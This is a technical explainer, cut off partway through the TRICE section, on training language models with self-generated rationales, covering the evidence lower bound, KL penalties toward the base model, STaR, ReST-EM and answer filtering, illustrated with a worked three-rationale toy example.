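# Training language models on self-generated rationales with a KL penalty toward the base model

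## Rationales as latent variables and the KL penalty as a prior

A language model assigns probabilities to text and writes by sampling from them, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. These models tend to answer problems in mathematics, logic and everyday reasoning more accurately if they first write out some intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, a reasoning trace or a rationale. A prompt that asks for step-by-step work is often enough to get a rationale, but many of the resulting rationales contain mistakes. Since 2022, a line of research has tried to train models to write better ones.

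In this line of work, the model writes its own rationales. It reads a question, writes some reasoning and gives an answer, and training then makes the reasoning that leads to the known right answer more likely. Fine-tuning the model (continuing its training) on good rationales written by people would be more direct, but few exist. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023) note in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* that rationales are expensive to produce by hand, whereas questions with bare answers are much easier to find.

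That recipe rewards any text that raises the chance of the right answer, even if the text is unreadable or irrelevant. Many of the methods therefore subtract a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty from the training objective. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, in nats, the natural-logarithm counterpart of bits. The penalty grows as the model being trained moves away from a reference model, usually the base model (the model before this training began). A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's weight.

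The KL penalty helps keep training from damaging the model's fluency. It also follows from probability theory, with β equal to 1, if we treat the rationale as an unobserved variable and the base model as its prior distribution.

### The sum over rationales

Write x for the question, z for the rationale and y for the right answer. The model draws a rationale with probability p(z|x), and after that rationale it gives the right answer with probability p(y|x,z). Many different rationales can end in the same answer, so the total probability of the right answer is a sum over all of them:

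p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · p(y|x,z)

The rationale z is a latent variable, because the data contain questions x and answers y but never the text in between. The distribution p(z|x) is the prior over rationales, and p(y|x), the sum of p(z|x)p(y|x,z) over all rationales, is the marginal likelihood. Phan and colleagues train a model to maximise the average log marginal likelihood over a set of questions. *Amortizing Intractable Inference in Large Language Models* (Hu, Jain and colleagues, 2023) starts from the same formula.

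Suppose the base model can write only three rationales for some question. A is the usual approach, and it mostly leads to a wrong answer. B is a sounder method that the model writes less often. C is a rare, odd-looking text, such as a string of half-finished words and symbols, after which the model always gives the right answer.

| Rationale | Prior | Chance of the right answer | Product | Posterior |
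|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0.1 | 0.07 | 0.219 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.8 | 0.20 | 0.625 |
| C | 0.05 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.156 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.32 | 1.000 |

The marginal likelihood is 0.32, and its natural logarithm is −1.139.

The sum is easy to compute by hand for three rationales but infeasible for a real model, because it runs over every possible text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^1000 different texts of 200 tokens each. We can estimate the sum by sampling some rationales and averaging the probability of the right answer after each. But the training objective is the logarithm of the sum, and *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) points out that samples give no unbiased estimate of that logarithm's gradient (the direction in which to change the model's weights). Sampling is also inefficient on the questions from which the model has most to learn. If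 only one rationale in a thousand leads to the right answer, finding one takes a thousand samples on average.

The last column of the table holds the posterior over rationales, the distribution of z given both the question and the right answer. Bayes' rule gives it as

p(z|x,y) = p(z|x) · p(y|x,z) / p(y|x)

Rationale A makes up 70% of the base model's samples but only 22% of the samples that reach the correct answer. B's share rises from 25% to 62.5%, and C's share triples.

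The posterior matters for training because, as Phan and colleagues derive, the gradient of the log marginal likelihood equals the ordinary fine-tuning gradient averaged over rationales from the posterior. Anyone who could sample from the posterior could therefore train on the samples as if a person had written them. Hu and colleagues explain why these samples are hard to get. One can easily compute the probability of a complete text, with question, rationale and answer together, by running it through the model and multiplying the token probabilities. But writing a rationale from the posterior, left to right, requires knowing at each token how likely every possible continuation is to end in y, which is another enormous sum. The same problem arises outside question answering. One of their examples gives the model the first and last sentences of a story, in which a cat is hungry and then sleepy,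 and asks for the middle one, in which she eats a mouse. A model that writes only forwards has no direct way to sample a middle that fits a given ending.

### Majority voting as an estimate of the marginal

Self-consistency, a popular technique, sums over rationales without any training. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*. They prompted a model with a few worked examples, sampled many rationales for the same question, discarded the rationales and returned the most frequent answer. They tested PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, on the grade-school mathematics problems of the GSM8K benchmark. Its accuracy rose from 56.5% with a single rationale, made of the most likely token at each step, to 74.4% with 40 samples per question. Gains were smaller in weaker models such as UL2, which has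 20 billion parameters and went from 4.1% to 7.3%.

Sampling a rationale and an answer together, then discarding the rationale, is equivalent to sampling an answer from the marginal distribution p(y|x). The share of votes an answer receives is therefore an estimate of its marginal probability. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2024) prove in *Language Models Are Hidden Reasoners* that this share converges to the marginal probability as the number of samples grows. *Revisiting Self-Consistency from Dynamic Distributional Alignment Perspective on Answer Aggregation* (2025) also describes voting as a Monte Carlo estimator of the answer distribution.

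The vote converges to the model's most likely answer, which may be wrong. In the toy case, the right answer gets 32% of the votes, and wrong answers from rationale A get 63% (0.70 × 0.9). If A always contains the same mistake, one wrong answer gets at least 63% of the votes, and more sampling makes that answer more certain to win. If A's mistakes scatter over ten different numbers, 32% is enough for the right answer to win. Wang and colleagues' working hypothesis is that correct reasoning tends to agree on a final answer more than incorrect reasoning does, as in the second case.

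They also tried weighting each vote by the probability of its text, and the result looks odd at first. On GSM8K with PaLM-540B, weighted votes scored 59.9%, far below the 74.4% of a plain count. The latent-variable view accounts for the direction of the drop. Sampling already produces a likely rationale more often than an unlikely one, so weighting by probability counts the same thing twice, and the total estimates a sum of squared probabilities in place of the marginal. When Wang and colleagues adjusted the weights for length, the weights came out nearly equal and accuracy returned to 74.1%. (A small qualification: they sampled PaLM at a temperature of 0.7 and only from the 40 likeliest tokens at each step, so the votes estimate the marginal of a slightly sharpened PaLM.)

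Voting also requires answers to match exactly, so correct programs that differ only in their variable names split the vote. Arzhantsev, Sakhi and Chopin (2026), in *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening*, avoid this by working directly with the marginal p(y|x). They raise it to a power α and renormalise, which increases the relative probability of well-supported answers. As α goes to infinity, only the best-supported answer remains, which is equivalent to self-consistency. For a whole-number power K, the expression expands into K independent rationales, so their decoder writes one answer token by token, picking tokens that several rationales support at once. In their tests, the method gave the best results on code but stayed close to majority voting on mathematics, where exact matching is easy.

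### The evidence lower bound

Voting sums over rationales at inference time. Doing the same during training requires an objective whose gradient can be estimated from samples. The standard solution is to maximise a lower bound on the log marginal likelihood.

Let q(z) be any distribution over rationales from which one can sample. Multiply and divide each term of the sum by q(z):

log p(y|x) = log Σ_z q(z) · [ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z) / q(z) ]

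The sum is now an average under q. Jensen's inequality states that the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms, because the logarithm's curve bends downward. Moving the logarithm inside therefore gives

log p(y|x) ≥ Σ_z q(z) · log [ p(z|x) · p(y|x,z) / q(z) ]

and splitting the logarithm on the right gives

log p(y|x) ≥ E_q[log p(y|x,z)] − KL(q ‖ p(z|x))

where E_q stands for the average over rationales from q. The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO. Its first term is high when the rationales make the right answer probable. Its second term is a KL penalty toward the prior, and nobody had to add it by hand.

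How loose is the bound? By Bayes' rule, p(z|x) · p(y|x,z) equals p(y|x) · p(z|x,y). Put that into the second formula, and p(y|x) comes out of the average as a constant:

ELBO = log p(y|x) − KL(q ‖ p(z|x,y))

The gap between the log marginal likelihood and the ELBO is the KL divergence from q to the posterior, which is never negative and is zero only if the two distributions are the same. For a fixed model, any change to q that raises the ELBO therefore brings q closer to the posterior in this measure, even though nobody can compute the posterior or the marginal likelihood.

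If q is the prior in the toy case, the KL term is zero and the bound is the average log-probability of the right answer over the base model's rationales: 0.70 × log 0.1 + 0.25 × log 0.8 + 0.05 × log 1, or −1.668. This is 0.528 nats below the true value of −1.139, a gap equal to the KL divergence from the prior to the posterior. Tang and colleagues build their training method on this simple version, with the model's own rationales as q. If q is the posterior instead, the average log-probability rises to −0.643 and the KL penalty subtracts 0.496, so the bound equals the true value of −1.139.

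### The two directions of KL divergence

KL(q ‖ p) is the average of log q(z) − log p(z) over samples from q. KL(p ‖ q) instead averages log p(z) − log q(z) over samples from p, and usually has a different value. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) uses the customary names for the case where p is a fixed target and q is the model to fit, calling KL(p ‖ q) forward and KL(q ‖ p) reverse. The gap between the ELBO and the log-likelihood is a reverse KL divergence.

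Forward KL averages over the target, so it becomes infinite if the model gives zero probability to something the target contains. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes how this forces a model to spread its probability over all of the training data. Ordinary fine-tuning on written examples minimises forward KL. Reverse KL averages over the model's outputs, and leaving out part of the target adds comparatively little to the divergence. Forward KL is usually called mode-covering and reverse KL mode-seeking.

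For the toy posterior (0.219, 0.625, 0.156), forward and reverse KL give opposite rankings of two candidates for q, the base model's prior and a collapsed model that always writes B. The forward KL is 0.496 nats for the prior and infinite for the collapsed model, because the collapsed model never writes A or C. The reverse KL is 0.528 nats for the prior and 0.470 for the collapsed model, so the collapsed model has the higher ELBO, at −1.609 against −1.668.

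A model free to take any distribution would do better than either candidate, because it would reach the posterior under both directions of the KL. The choice of direction matters only when the model is constrained, for example by limited capacity or, more relevantly for language models, by having to use one set of weights for every question. Reinforcement-learning methods for reasoning use reverse KL, even though forward KL might seem safer for keeping a variety of rationales. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) explains that forward KL needs samples from the target, which nobody has.

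The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) argues that fine-tuning with reverse KL, which is mode-seeking, makes a model forget less of what it already knew than fine-tuning with forward KL does, although forward KL's broad coverage might suggest the opposite. In its account, the target of fine-tuning is new data, and forward KL stretches the model to cover that data, which pulls probability away from old behaviour, whereas reverse KL can shift one mode toward the target and leave the others where they were.

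The KL penalty, KL(q ‖ p(z|x)), also averages over what the trained model writes, which limits how large it can get. If the model writes only B, which has prior probability 1/4, the penalty is log 4, or 1.386 nats. If it writes only C, which has prior probability 1/20, the penalty is log 20, or 2.996 nats. The penalty is larger for text that is rarer under the prior, but for a model that writes a single rationale, it is never more than minus the logarithm of that rationale's prior probability.

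### Training on sampled rationales

Raising the ELBO requires its gradient, but choosing a token is a discrete step that can't be differentiated. Policy-gradient methods instead sample several rationales, score each one, and subtract the average score of the others. They then adjust the weights to make rationales with a positive result more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose the model samples rationales A and B, and the log-probabilities of the right answer, which serve as the scores, are −2.303 and −0.223. After subtraction, A gets −2.079 and B gets +2.079, so the update moves probability from A to B. The KL penalty adds β · (log π₀(z) − log π_θ(z)) to the score of each rationale z, where π₀ is the base model and π_θ is the model being trained.

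The gradient in Tang and colleagues' method has a second part that resembles ordinary fine-tuning and raises the probability of the right answer after each sampled rationale. This part improves how the model uses its reasoning, while the first part improves the reasoning itself.

Their paper also uses a tighter bound, which comes from *Importance Weighted Autoencoders* (2015), a paper by Burda and colleagues on a different kind of generative model. The idea is to average over several rationales before taking the logarithm:

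E[ log ( (1/n) · Σ_i p(y|x,z_i) ) ], with z_1, …, z_n from the model

For n = 1 this is the simple bound, which is −1.668 in the toy case. Two samples give −1.466 and four give −1.309. The bound never loosens as n grows, and under mild conditions it converges to the log marginal likelihood. *Importance Weighting and Variational Inference* (2018) explains why it tightens. The average has the correct mean for every n, but with more samples it is less often close to zero, where the logarithm falls steeply. A single draw from the toy model gives the low value 0.1 in 70% of cases. The average is that low only if every draw is A, which happens in 49% of cases with two draws and 24% with four.

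The multi-sample bound also makes the objective more tolerant of variety within a group, because one good rationale largely makes up for a bad one. If the model draws A and B together, the mean of their log-probabilities is −1.263, whereas the logarithm of their mean probability is −0.799. However, all n rationales now share one score, and Tang and colleagues report that the policy-gradient part tends to have high variance as n increases. To reduce this variance, they subtract from the shared score, for each rationale, the value that the group would have had without it.

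### Reward with a KL penalty as a Bayesian update

KL penalties were common in language-model training before anyone applied them to rationales. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, engineers first fit a reward function to people's judgments of which of two texts is better, and then train the model to write text with a high reward r, minus β times the KL divergence from the original model:

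J(q) = E_q[r(z)] − β · KL(q ‖ π₀)

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, first consider this objective with β = 0. The best policy then puts all its probability on the text with the highest reward, or on the few texts that tie for it. They call this distribution collapse and stress that it is distinct from a faulty reward or poor exploration, because it would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited search. They cite loss of fluency and diversity in translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation as evidence that it happens in practice. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that at β = 0 the objective contains no reference to the base model, so nothing in it preserves that model's capabilities.

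With β above zero the best distribution is

π_opt(z) = π₀(z) · exp(r(z)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes two lines. Take logarithms and rearrange, which gives r(z) = β · log π_opt(z) − β · log π₀(z) + β · log Z. Substitute this for r in the objective, and the terms with π₀ cancel:

J(q) = β · log Z − β · KL(q ‖ π_opt)

Since β · log Z does not depend on q, maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL divergence from q to π_opt. This divergence is different from the KL penalty in the objective, which measures how far q is from the base model. Hwang, Suri and colleagues (2026) rely on the same equivalence in *Agentic Monte Carlo*, where they leave the language model unchanged and train a separate, smaller model to steer its samples toward π_opt.

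Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, exp(r/β) as the evidence, and π_opt as the posterior. For an arbitrary reward, this reading is partly figurative, because exp(r/β) need not be the probability of anything. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) therefore describes a generalised Bayes update with a pseudo-likelihood. The mathematics predates language models, and *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) notes that physicists call the same distribution the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution.

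For rationales the reading can be literal. Let the reward be the log-probability of the right answer, r(z) = log p(y|x,z). Then exp(r/β) is p(y|x,z) raised to the power 1/β, and the optimum is

π_opt(z) = π₀(z) · p(y|x,z)^(1/β) / Z

At β = 1 the exponent disappears. Z is the marginal likelihood, π_opt is the true posterior over rationales, and J is the ELBO. (The appendix of Korbak and colleagues covers this case. It assumes β = 1 and a reward that never exceeds zero, so that exp(r) is a proper probability, and a log-probability meets that condition.)

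The toy case confirms that training leaves the model unchanged once it reaches the posterior. At that point, the penalised scores are −2.303 + 1.163 for A, −0.223 − 0.916 for B and 0 − 1.139 for C. Up to rounding, all three equal the log marginal likelihood, −1.139. Because every rationale has the same score, the policy gradient is zero.

Korbak and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion, that reinforcement learning is the wrong frame for fine-tuning language models. They argue that reward maximisation degenerates without a KL term, while generative distributional control, which minimises the forward KL divergence to a target without maximising a reward, does about as well as reward maximisation with the KL penalty. They therefore attribute the penalised method's success to the divergence. Their evidence comes mostly from open-ended text generation, where varied output is desirable. The case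 is less obvious for questions with one right answer, as they concede in a footnote about tasks where only the best output counts. They reply there that a model with a full distribution can express uncertainty, and that self-consistency needs a distribution to sample from. They also admit that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing training settings, which include β.

### What β does to the optimum

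When the reward is a log-probability, the theory singles out β = 1. Published methods use much smaller values, such as 0.25 and 0.05 in Chen and colleagues' work and 0.001 in Tang and colleagues'. The toy case shows how a smaller β changes the target distribution of training.

| β | A | B | C | Chance of the right answer | KL from the base model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.700 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0.32 | 0 |
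| 1 | 0.219 | 0.625 | 0.156 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.672 | 0.328 | 0.87 | 1.28 |
| 0.05 | below 0.0001 | 0.055 | 0.945 | 0.99 | 2.70 |
| Limit as β goes to 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 |

C's share rises from 16% at β = 1 to 33% at 0.25 and 95% at 0.05. Raising a probability to the power n gives the chance of n independent successes in a row. At β = 0.25, where the exponent 1/β is 4, the optimum is therefore the posterior one would hold after the same rationale had produced the right answer four times out of four. At β = 0.05 it is the posterior after twenty out of twenty, although the data contain the answer only once. B succeeds 80% of the time, so its chance of twenty successes in a row is about 1%.

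C's reward is higher than B's by log(1.0/0.8), or 0.223. But C is five times rarer than B under the prior, so the KL penalty offsets this advantage by β log 5, or 1.609β. The two rationales are equally likely at the optimum when β = 0.139, and C is more likely than B only when β is lower.

A small β is still a reasonable choice for someone who cares only about accuracy. The posterior describes which rationales probably lay behind a right answer, but sampling rationales from it does not maximize accuracy. A model that matches the posterior gets the toy question right 68% of the time, while the optimum at β = 0.05 gets it right 99% of the time. However, a small β weakens the pull toward text that the base model would have written.

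Whether that loss matters depends on what C is. C could be gibberish that happens to trigger the right answer, or it could be an elegant argument that the base model seldom finds, in which case training is meant to move probability to it. The prior measures only how rare a text is under the base model, so it holds back a good argument as much as equally rare gibberish.

The objective is guaranteed to be a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the answer for every q, as is often claimed for these methods, only when β is at least 1. At β = 0.25, the best value of the toy objective is −0.470, which is above the log marginal likelihood of −1.139. When β is below 1, the objective is better described as a reward with a tunable penalty. The same description fits the version in which a program checks the final answer and gives a reward of 1 or 0.

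### A prior that stays or a prior that moves

The prior p(z|x) has so far been the base model's. It does not have to remain so.

Chen and colleagues keep the prior fixed throughout training, with π₀ as the model before training. Hu and colleagues also define their target posterior using a frozen model. Tang and colleagues prove that a penalty toward a frozen reference, with coefficient 1 and applied only to the rationale, turns their objective into an ELBO for a hybrid model in which the reference writes the rationale and the trained model gives the answer. (Their experiments apply the penalty to the whole response, as is common practice, so the lemma describes a closely related objective rather than the one they used.) Under a frozen prior, training can still raise the marginal likelihood by making better use of the rationales that the base model tends to write. If the model learned to recover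 from A's usual slip, so that A led to the right answer half the time, the marginal would rise from 0.32 to 0.60. The penalty would still discourage C throughout training, because C's prior probability stays at 5% however often the trained model writes it.

Alternatively, the prior can be the model under training. Phan and colleagues maximise the marginal likelihood in this form, and the ELBO in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) also has such a prior. In the toy case, suppose each round of training moves the model all the way to its posterior, which then becomes the prior for the next round. The first round gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.219, 0.625 and 0.156, as before. The second multiplies these by the answer probabilities again and renormalises, which gives 0.032, 0.737 and 0.230. After k rounds the distribution is proportional to π₀(z) · p(y|x,z)^k, which is the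 frozen-prior optimum at β = 1/k. Four rounds therefore give the row for β = 0.25 in the table above. Twenty rounds put 95% of the probability on C, even though each round follows Bayes' rule with β = 1.

The match is exact only for complete updates on a single question. Real training takes partial steps and uses one set of weights for thousands of questions, but the effect has the same direction. How strongly a method holds its rationales to those of the base model depends on both the value of β and whether the base model remains the prior, and the methods published since 2022 differ on the second point.

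## Self-Taught Reasoner: keeping the rationales that reach the right answer

This line of research begins with the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), which has no KL penalty. A model attempts every question in a training set, then trains on its rationales that ended in the right answer. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (*STaR*, 2022) started with a small set of worked examples that included rationales (ten for one task). The rest of their training data had only questions and answers.

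### The loop

Each round has four steps:

1. The model reads some worked examples and then a question (few-shot prompting). It writes a rationale and an answer, taking the most likely token each time.
2. If the answer is right, the rationale goes into the training set.
3. If the answer is wrong, the model tries again with the right answer marked in the question, which Zelikman and colleagues call rationalization. A rationale that now ends in the right answer also goes into the training set, but without the hint, as if the model had found it unaided.
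4. Fine-tuning the original model on this set produces the model for the next round.

The rounds continue until accuracy stops rising. In one worked example for the third step, the question is where you put your grapes just before checking out. The option "grocery cart" is labeled CORRECT as a hint, and the rationale explains that groceries go there before checkout. Without such hints, questions the model fails add nothing to training, and progress ends once the model stops solving new questions.

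### Results with GPT-J

Zelikman and colleagues trained GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on three tasks. The first was adding numbers of up to five digits, with the carrying written out. Given only worked examples, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After 16 rounds of STaR, its overall accuracy was 89.5%, compared with 76.3% for a baseline trained on 10,000 sums without rationales. Hints sped up learning, and one round with them raised two-digit accuracy to 32%. Without hints, the model generally had to master one length before it made progress on the next.

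The other two tasks were GSM8K and CommonsenseQA, a set of five-option questions about everyday knowledge.

| GPT-J, accuracy in % | CommonsenseQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Worked examples, answer only | 20.9 | 3.0 |
| Worked examples with rationales | 36.6 | 3.1 |
| Fine-tuned on answers only | 60.0 | 5.8 |
| STaR without hints | 68.8 | 10.1 |
| STaR with hints | 72.5 | 10.7 |

On CommonsenseQA, the full method nearly matched the 73.0% scored by GPT-3, a model 30 times larger that was fine-tuned on the answers. Hints added 3.7 points there. On GSM8K they added 0.6 points, or about 8 of the 1,319 test questions, and the run with hints had 12 more rounds, so this is weak evidence that the hints helped. GPT-J failed most of the GSM8K training questions, yet hinted rationales covered only 1.2% of the set, because the model could seldom write a rationale that reached the correct answer even when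 given that answer.

The filter checks only the final answer, and a random guess on CommonsenseQA is right 20% of the time, so some poor rationales pass. One hinted rationale in the appendix of *STaR* (2022), for a question about what would easily hide a snake, restates the question ("The answer must be something that would hide a snake") and then names the thick forest. Zelikman and colleagues comment that rationales built this way look more like template-matching than reasoning. Still, training seems to have improved the reasoning somewhat. The researchers asked 20 crowdworkers to rank rationales for questions that GPT-J had answered correctly both before and after STaR, and the workers were 30% more likely to rank STaR's version higher.

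### Filtering as expectation-maximisation

Suppose the model samples its rationales instead of always taking the most likely token. In the toy case from the previous section, 1,000 attempts contain about 700 with rationale A (the usual approach), 250 with B (the sounder one) and 50 with C (the odd-looking text). A reaches the right answer 10% of the time, B 80% and C always, so the filter keeps 70, 200 and 50. Their shares of the surviving attempts are 21.9%, 62.5% and 15.6%, which is the posterior over rationales. Sampling and discarding failures, known as rejection sampling, is a simple way to draw from the posterior, but it requires many samples for hard questions.

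Expectation-maximisation (EM) is an algorithm for fitting models with unobserved variables. It alternates between finding the posterior under the current model and refitting the model to that posterior. *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023) derives the filtering loop from the ELBO as a form of EM. When the model is fixed, the best q is the posterior, which the filter samples. When q is fixed, the best model is the one that gives samples from q the highest average log-probability, which is the quantity ordinary fine-tuning maximises. If both steps are exact, neither can lower the ELBO.

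STaR's steps are far from exact EM. STaR takes the most likely token each time, so it generates one rationale per question, which in the toy case is A. A usually leads to a wrong answer, so the question tends to drop out of the training set even though the model could solve it 32% of the time. Zelikman and colleagues avoided sampling because, at temperatures of 0.5 or 0.7, more right answers came with wrong reasoning and the resulting models were worse. On addition, the written-out working degenerated into meaningless text. The hints also depart from EM, because rationales written after seeing the answer need not follow the posterior. Phan and colleagues therefore describe STaR as a biased form of EM.

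### Filtering as a policy gradient

Zelikman and colleagues themselves present STaR as an approximate policy gradient. Give each attempt a reward of 1 if its answer ŷ is right and 0 otherwise. The expected reward on a question is then p(y|x), and its gradient is

∇p(y|x) = E[ 1(ŷ = y) · ∇ log p(z, ŷ|x) ]

where 1(ŷ = y) is the reward and the average runs over the model's own attempts. Failed attempts are multiplied by zero, which has the same effect as removing them from the training set.

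EM and the policy gradient agree on which rationales to learn from. They disagree on how much each question should count, because EM maximises the sum of log p(y|x) over questions and the policy gradient maximises the sum of p(y|x). The derivative of a logarithm gives ∇ log p(y|x) = ∇p(y|x) / p(y|x), and therefore

∇p(y|x) = p(y|x) · ∇ log p(y|x)

The policy gradient thus equals the log-likelihood gradient multiplied by the model's current accuracy on the question. A question the model solves 1% of the time has a weight of 0.01, and one it solves half the time has 0.5, so the harder question counts one-fiftieth as much. The filtered data has the same ratio, because 100 attempts at each question yield about 1 correct rationale for the harder question and 50 for the easier one.

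Phan and colleagues use this identity to explain why STaR tends to leave hard questions unsolved. When they ran it on GSM8K with a stronger model, it ended without a valid rationale for about a fifth of the training questions. In STaR itself the effect is closer to all-or-nothing, because a question gets full weight if the single most likely rationale succeeds, and otherwise its weight depends on the hint. If the hint works, the question still gets full weight, since a hinted rationale counts as much as any other.

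Maximising the sum of p(y|x) is sensible because it is the expected number of right answers. But the weighting means that a question the model could learn to solve barely affects the gradient until the model already solves it fairly often.

With several attempts per question, a simple remedy is to average over only the successful attempts instead of all of them. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) works out the effect for a finite number of attempts N. Its formula implies that the log-likelihood gradient is weighted by 1 − (1 − p)^N, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds, where p is the model's accuracy on the question. For the 1% question, the weight is 0.01 with one attempt, 0.28 with 32 and 0.63 with 100. Extra samples therefore reduce noise and also move the objective from the policy gradient's toward EM's.

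### What kept the model near its starting point

STaR's objective has no KL term, but one round of filtering still limits how much the model can change. If the new model exactly matches the distribution of the old model's successful attempts at a question, KL(new ‖ old) on that question is −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the old model's probability of reaching the correct answer. This is 0.69 nats for a question the old model solved half the time and 4.6 nats for one it solved 1% of the time.

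These moves could add up over many rounds, so the fourth step of the loop matters: every round fine-tunes the original pre-trained model, never the previous round's. Zelikman and colleagues say they do this to avoid overfitting. Restarting discards any damage from earlier rounds to the weights. Training was also gentle at first, with a learning rate of one millionth and only 40 steps in the first round.

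However, the rationales for each round still come from the previous round's model, so a habit that the filter favours can pass from one training set to the next despite the restart. If fine-tuning fits its data completely, the starting weights don't affect how the model answers those questions, and the prior moves as it did in the previous section's example, where C reached 95% after twenty rounds. Restarting also does less to keep the model close to the base model in later rounds, because the number of training steps grew by 20% per round and reached 7,912 by the thirtieth, almost 200 times the initial number.

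Restarting from the base model therefore mainly preserves behavior that the training set doesn't determine, such as the model's abilities on other tasks. A KL penalty toward the base model would also limit how far the rationales drift from what the base model would write.

Zelikman and colleagues found that keeping the worked examples in the prompt while the model wrote rationales also seemed to dramatically reduce "drift", in which later rationales grow less and less like the initial ones. The drawback they note is that a model tied to the first examples may also share their limitations.

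### ReST-EM

Singh and colleagues call their version of the loop ReST-EM. They sampled solutions from Google's PaLM 2 models, 32 for each problem in MATH, a set of competition problems, and 64 for each in APPS, a set of programming tasks. They left out hints, which in preliminary experiments had produced many more solutions with the right answer but wrong reasoning.

To stop easy problems from dominating, they kept at most ten correct solutions per problem. This softens the accuracy weighting only a little. With 32 attempts, a problem the model solves half the time yields about 16 correct solutions, while one it solves 1% of the time yields 0.32 on average. Cutting the 16 to ten lowers the ratio between the two problems from 50 to about 31.

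Accuracy on MATH rose by about 6 points for both the smaller and the larger model. The larger model reached 41.9% after three rounds, compared with 40.3% after a single round with three times as many samples, so repeating the loop helped slightly. APPS has about a third as many training problems, and most of the gain there came in the first round. Test accuracy then fell while training accuracy kept rising, which Singh and colleagues suspect was due to overfitting.

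They also compared restarting from the base model with continuing from the previous round's model. Both did about equally well on APPS, but restarting was substantially better on HumanEval, a programming benchmark outside the training data. This is what one would expect if restarting mainly protects abilities that the training set does not cover, although this is only one comparison on one model.

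### Filtering in recent training recipes

Developers still filter self-generated rationales in 2025 and 2026, but usually as one stage alongside reinforcement learning and less often as a repeated loop. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes how the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 sampled from a version near the end of reinforcement learning and kept the good samples for fine-tuning. This stage used about 600,000 reasoning examples and 200,000 others. According to *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), it started again from the base model, as each round of STaR does.

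*Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), which describes a model for robots and other physical tasks, justifies the same choice on the grounds that fine-tuning the reinforcement-learned model further would carry over its narrow range of outputs. The recipe runs the cycle once and keeps about a million rationales. A second model also grades the reasoning for coherence, which addresses STaR's reliance on the final answer alone.

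Smaller projects use filtering too. In *ActICL* (2026), each model trains on 4,000 of its own successful attempts at using tools, and *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) keeps at most two successes per weather question. *Marathoner* (2026) filters another model's samples, so it is distillation rather than self-training. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) merges separately trained experts without this filter, by training a single model to match them on its own samples.

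The filter matters. *daVinci-Agency* (2026) compares two versions of GLM-4.6, each fine-tuned on 1,181 self-generated examples. The average score was 0.421 with filtering and 0.205 without it, and the version trained without filtering was worse than the original model.

It is less clear whether filtering can match full reinforcement learning. The usual comparison is with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that scores each response against others to the same question and has its own form of accuracy weighting. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on correct samples was competitive with GRPO. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is it RL or Data?*, found that GRPO did much better on a synthetic counting task with a 4-billion-parameter model. With the same 100 training questions and the same number of samples, GRPO without a KL penalty reached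 78.8%, filtering 69.6% and the untrained model 67.3%.

Most of GRPO's gain came on hard problems, where filtering gave almost none. Hard questions made up 34 of the 100 in training but produced only 595 of the 7,961 correct samples, much as expected from the accuracy weighting. This shortage can't fully explain the difference, because GRPO also learns from failures and draws fresh samples at every step, whereas Chaudhry's filtering sampled once from the base model. Fresh samples probably account for some of the difference between the two studies' results. In a related comparison, on the 73 questions that the base model solved sometimes but not always, three rounds of filtering with new samples closed about 30% of the gap to GRPO.

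## TRICE: maximising the probability of the answer over all rationales

STaR gives little weight to questions the model seldom solves, because its policy gradient scales with accuracy. In 2023, Phan and colleagues at Google avoided this by training on the log marginal likelihood of the answer. The gradient of that objective is an average over the posterior over rationales, which is hard to sample from. Their method, TRICE (Tuning Rationales with Independence-Chain Expectation-maximization), therefore stores one rationale per question and replaces it whenever the model generates another that reaches the right answer. TRICE has no KL penalty, and its prior is the model being trained.

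### The gradient as an average over the posterior

TRICE treats the final answer as part of the rationale. A text z ends with a phrase such as "The answer is (a)", and a checker c(z,y) returns 1 if that answer is y and 0 if it isn't. The marginal likelihood is then the total probability of all texts that end in the right answer:

p(y|x) = Σ_z p(z|x) · c(z,y)

Because ∇ log p equals ∇p / p, the gradient of each p(z|x) is p(z|x) · ∇ log p(z|x), and the gradient of the log marginal likelihood is

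∇ log p(y|x) = Σ_z [ p(z|x) · c(z,y) / p(y|x) ] · ∇ log p(z|x)

By Bayes' rule, the expression in square brackets is the posterior p(z|x,y). The factor ∇ log p(z|x) is the gradient of ordinary fine-tuning on the text z. The checker adds no term to the gradient because it has no trainable parameters.

The posterior weights add up to 1 for every question, so hard questions count as much as easy ones.

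### One remembered rationale per question

TRICE begins by filling its memory with one rationale per question. Each training step then goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of questions and look up their stored rationales.
2. Have the current model write one new rationale for each question, without seeing the answer.
3. If the new rationale reaches the right answer, store it in place of the old one. Otherwise keep the old one.
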